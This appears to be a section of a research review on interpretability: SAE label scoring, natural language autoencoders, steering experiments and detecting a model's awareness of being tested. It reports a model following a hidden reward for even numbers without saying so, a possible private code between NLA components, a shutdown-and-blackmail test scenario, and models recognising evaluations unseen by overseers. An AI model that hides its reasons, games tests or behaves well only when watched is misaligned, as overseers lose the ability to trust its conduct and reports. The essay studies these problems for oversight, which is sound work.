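Later work, such as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), extended the approach to SAE features. One model still writes a label and another tests it, but the test is often simpler. In "detection", the scoring model reads the label and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active in the passage. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. The widely used benchmark SAEBench measures the share of new passages that the scoring model judges correctly, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

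A wrong label can score very well on such a test. The feature labelled "references to coffee" actually fired on the token "coff", and so also on "coffin". Suppose the test has 100 passages that activate the feature, 98 about coffee and two about coffins, and 100 that don't. A perfect scorer would get 198 of the 200 right (0.99) with the label "coffee" and all 200 right (1.00) with the label "coff". A real scorer's mistakes would easily hide that difference. In general, if two labels lead to the same prediction on 98% of the test passages, their scores can't differ by more than two percentage points.

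Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers themselves warned that the score can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it, so a label that scores well may fail on different text. Testing more passages of the same sort doesn't help. A researcher has to look for passages that have one property but not the other, which requires having already thought of the rival label. Even a perfect score would concern only what activates the feature, not what the feature does.

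The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did. In one small model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation score, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) also points out that one label can fit many features. It considers scoring a label by whether it distinguishes its own feature from similar ones.

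Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can do well on some of these tests without using the label. In fuzzing tests stored on the website Neuronpedia, passages that didn't activate a feature had 3.6 marks on average, and passages that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen found little sign that the language models were using this shortcut. The labels also carry some information about the features. On ordinary text without such clues, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it used the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

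### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one activation vector on one occasion, whereas a label describes one direction across many passages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the vector inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The other copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that the vector came from. It receives only the text and produces an estimate $\hat{a}$ of the original vector $a$. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat{a}$. The reconstructor learns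 by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The NLAs for the Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

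The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

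The descriptions carry information in their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the verbalizer were using a secret code. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the activations contained information that the model didn't report when asked directly.

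The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims about the text from the descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and among false claims, removing those related to the passage worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any one claim.

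### Identifying a state and characterising it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description if we want to know what a state does. Suppose a description has two parts: the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, because it helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. The second part characterises the state, because it is a claim about the state's role. If the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the first part alone, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

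The characterising part may affect the reconstruction, but it is then credited for bringing the vector closer to the original, which it can do without being true. Šekrst and Geld read the removal test the same way. They say a related false claim helps more than an unrelated one because it brings the vector closer to the original, and a true claim usually brings it closer still. They add that all the removed claims were about the text, so the test didn't cover claims about what a state was doing.

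A project from summer 2026, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the argument fairly directly on another small model. It started one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After training, the first NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, yet only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were plausible given the text, against 7.6% of the first's. One likely reason the second NLA's FVE was still so high is that Claude's false summaries quoted the last word correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

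This was a small model with little training data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible, as were 24% of its claims about details. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is evidence against using FVE as a measure of truth.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims with false ones instead of removing them. On a released NLA, the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, though the test was insensitive and the true figure is probably higher. In artificial data where Dingeto knew all the facts, the reconstruction had come to depend on some false wording. That wording had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor, so the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had apparently developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found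 little evidence of such codes in their own NLAs, but the training objective doesn't rule them out.

Developers can reduce false claims by rewarding true ones. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final stage of training, with a language model as judge, and claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But the judge could check claims only against the text, and it couldn't tell from a passage full of apologies whether the model had decided to soften bad news. They also found that longer training made NLAs worse at revealing some useful information, such as the method behind a mental calculation, even as reconstruction kept improving.

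Even if every claim the verbalizer makes about the text is true, its description may not settle what the internal state represents. Šekrst and Geld describe an internal state that is equally active when a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for that group of three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. The verbalizer might write "Texas", but its choice of word has several causes besides the internal state, including its fixed prompt, the summaries it first learned from and the penalty on changes of style.

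Testing more cities would help choose among the three descriptions. If the state is active for Marfa, a small town in Texas, but not for Atlanta, "Texas" is a better description than the other two. An ordinary experiment on inputs can establish this, and the reconstruction score adds no further evidence. A word in a description is therefore a candidate for the state's content, like the rows in the table for the invented dog feature.

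### Steering with edited descriptions

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that researchers can edit a description and change what the model does. In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's description of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor $R$, took the difference, and added it to the original activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

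$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text}), \qquad a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

A sceptic could say that adding a "mouse" vector simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit affected a choice between numbers through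 a word that wasn't itself a possible answer. (The result is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

Šekrst and Geld accept that words in a description can have such effects. They answer that only the steering tested the claim, since a false description of the same region would have had an equally good reconstruction score. They are right about the score, but their answer concedes a lot, because it implies that an NLA's description can be a hypothesis precise enough to test easily. They recommend a similar procedure themselves, in which one edits the characterising part of the description, checks whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, steers with the difference.

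The steering experiment also has a weakness. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so the difference between its vectors for "even is penalised" and "even is rewarded" probably resembles the difference between the model's own states after reading those phrases. Adding this difference could push the model towards odd numbers even if the original state had nothing to do with rewards, just as adding a sentence to the prompt might. A random vector doesn't control for this. A better control would be to add the same difference at a token where the NLA's description doesn't mention the reward. If that worked equally well, the experiment would be little evidence about the state that the NLA had described.

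Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text is a stricter test, because the original activation no longer contributes. In the rhyme experiment, this didn't change the behaviour of Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Haiku result is quite strong evidence that the description captured what the activation contributes to the line.

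### Awareness of being tested

The most important use of NLAs so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, and the tests lose much of their value if the model behaves well only because it has recognised them. Researchers can easily spot evaluation awareness when the model mentions it, but it may not, and they have no known correct answers against which to check an NLA's descriptions of this state.

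In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and that the engineer is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion of a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged a transcript if the description at any of those tokens referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work and more than 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned being tested. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised the rate, and steering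 away from it lowered the rate.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They deny that these comparisons show it to be a belief about being tested, because a state that registered artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way. Some of the flagged descriptions support their objection. One read "Consistent with swebench task format", which describes the format of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Both of the flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, not evaluations of the model.

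Their objection is less convincing for the steering. The researchers got the steering direction by comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched prompt, so it shouldn't contain much about benchmark formats. But they added it at every layer, including the one the NLA describes, so the NLA may just have described the vector they had added.

To distinguish the two readings, we need cases in which they predict different things:

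| Case | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state registers artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question, with good evidence that a student needs help with homework | Weak | Strong |
| Realistic request, with good evidence that it is a test | Strong | Weak |

The evidence has to be indirect, because a prompt that mentions a test might activate only a representation of testing as a topic. For example, a researcher could tell the model that Northgate is a company that exists only in safety tests and that Southgate is a real customer, and later give it a realistic request from Northgate. The control would swap the two names in the descriptions. Both prompts would then be equally realistic and contain the same words, so a difference in the state would have to come from combining the description of Northgate with the fact that it sent the request, which a belief would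 do but a detector of artificial prompts would not.

Newer studies test whether descriptions reveal why a model acted as it did. An auditor who reads that a model suspected a test, for example, wants to know whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected model behaviour and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other language models then tried to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Neither NLA descriptions nor labelled SAE features improved their predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the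 edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing built a test of the same kind around misleading hints. Qwen3-8B answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the right answer every time until the last question, where it indicated a wrong one. A judge had to tell from an NLA description whether the hint had caused the model's mistake, and the researchers checked the judge's answer by removing the hint. Performance improved early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, an NLA could reliably show that a model has detected signs of a test without reliably showing whether its good behaviour depends on them.

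### Logging what a system believes and wants

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding the right concepts isn't enough to interpret a system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents a whole proposition, such as that a war has begun, it matters a great deal whether the system takes this to be true or has it as a goal. Philosophers call attitudes of this kind, such as belief and desire, propositional attitudes.

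Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build "thought loggers", which would list a system's most relevant attitudes as they occur. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain move will win. To avoid an argument about minds, he allows generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have. He considers probes, SAEs and written reasoning as possible methods. Probes require someone to choose the propositions beforehand, SAEs are better at finding concepts than propositions, and written reasoning is often unfaithful to the process behind it.

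NLAs appeared more than a year later and seem to fill the gap, since they produce open-ended text without a prepared list, but their output isn't yet a thought log. Finding that 20% of transcripts were flagged doesn't support an entry such as "judgment, probability 0.2: I am being tested". If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had an independent one in 1,000 chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would be falsely flagged, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading their rates as the model's degree of belief.

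Getting from activations to entries in the log also requires a theory of content, which Chalmers, following Fodor, calls psychosemantics. He thinks most such theories rely on information, use, or both. Theories based on information favour the artificial prompt as the content of the state that NLAs describe, because the state can depend on the test only through the prompt (the distality problem). Theories based on use could favour the test instead, if the state combined with other information, as in the Northgate example, and led to behaviour that made sense only for a system being tested. Chalmers expects use to matter more for abstract concepts, and being tested is a fairly abstract concept.

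Whether an internal state means "I am being tested" or "this prompt looks artificial" makes little difference for some purposes. An auditor who wants to predict how a model will behave after release can manage with a list of the prompts that activate the state and the effects it has. The difference matters for judging whether the model has made a mistake. If a customer's exam-style question activates the state, the model is wrong about its situation under the first meaning but right under the second.
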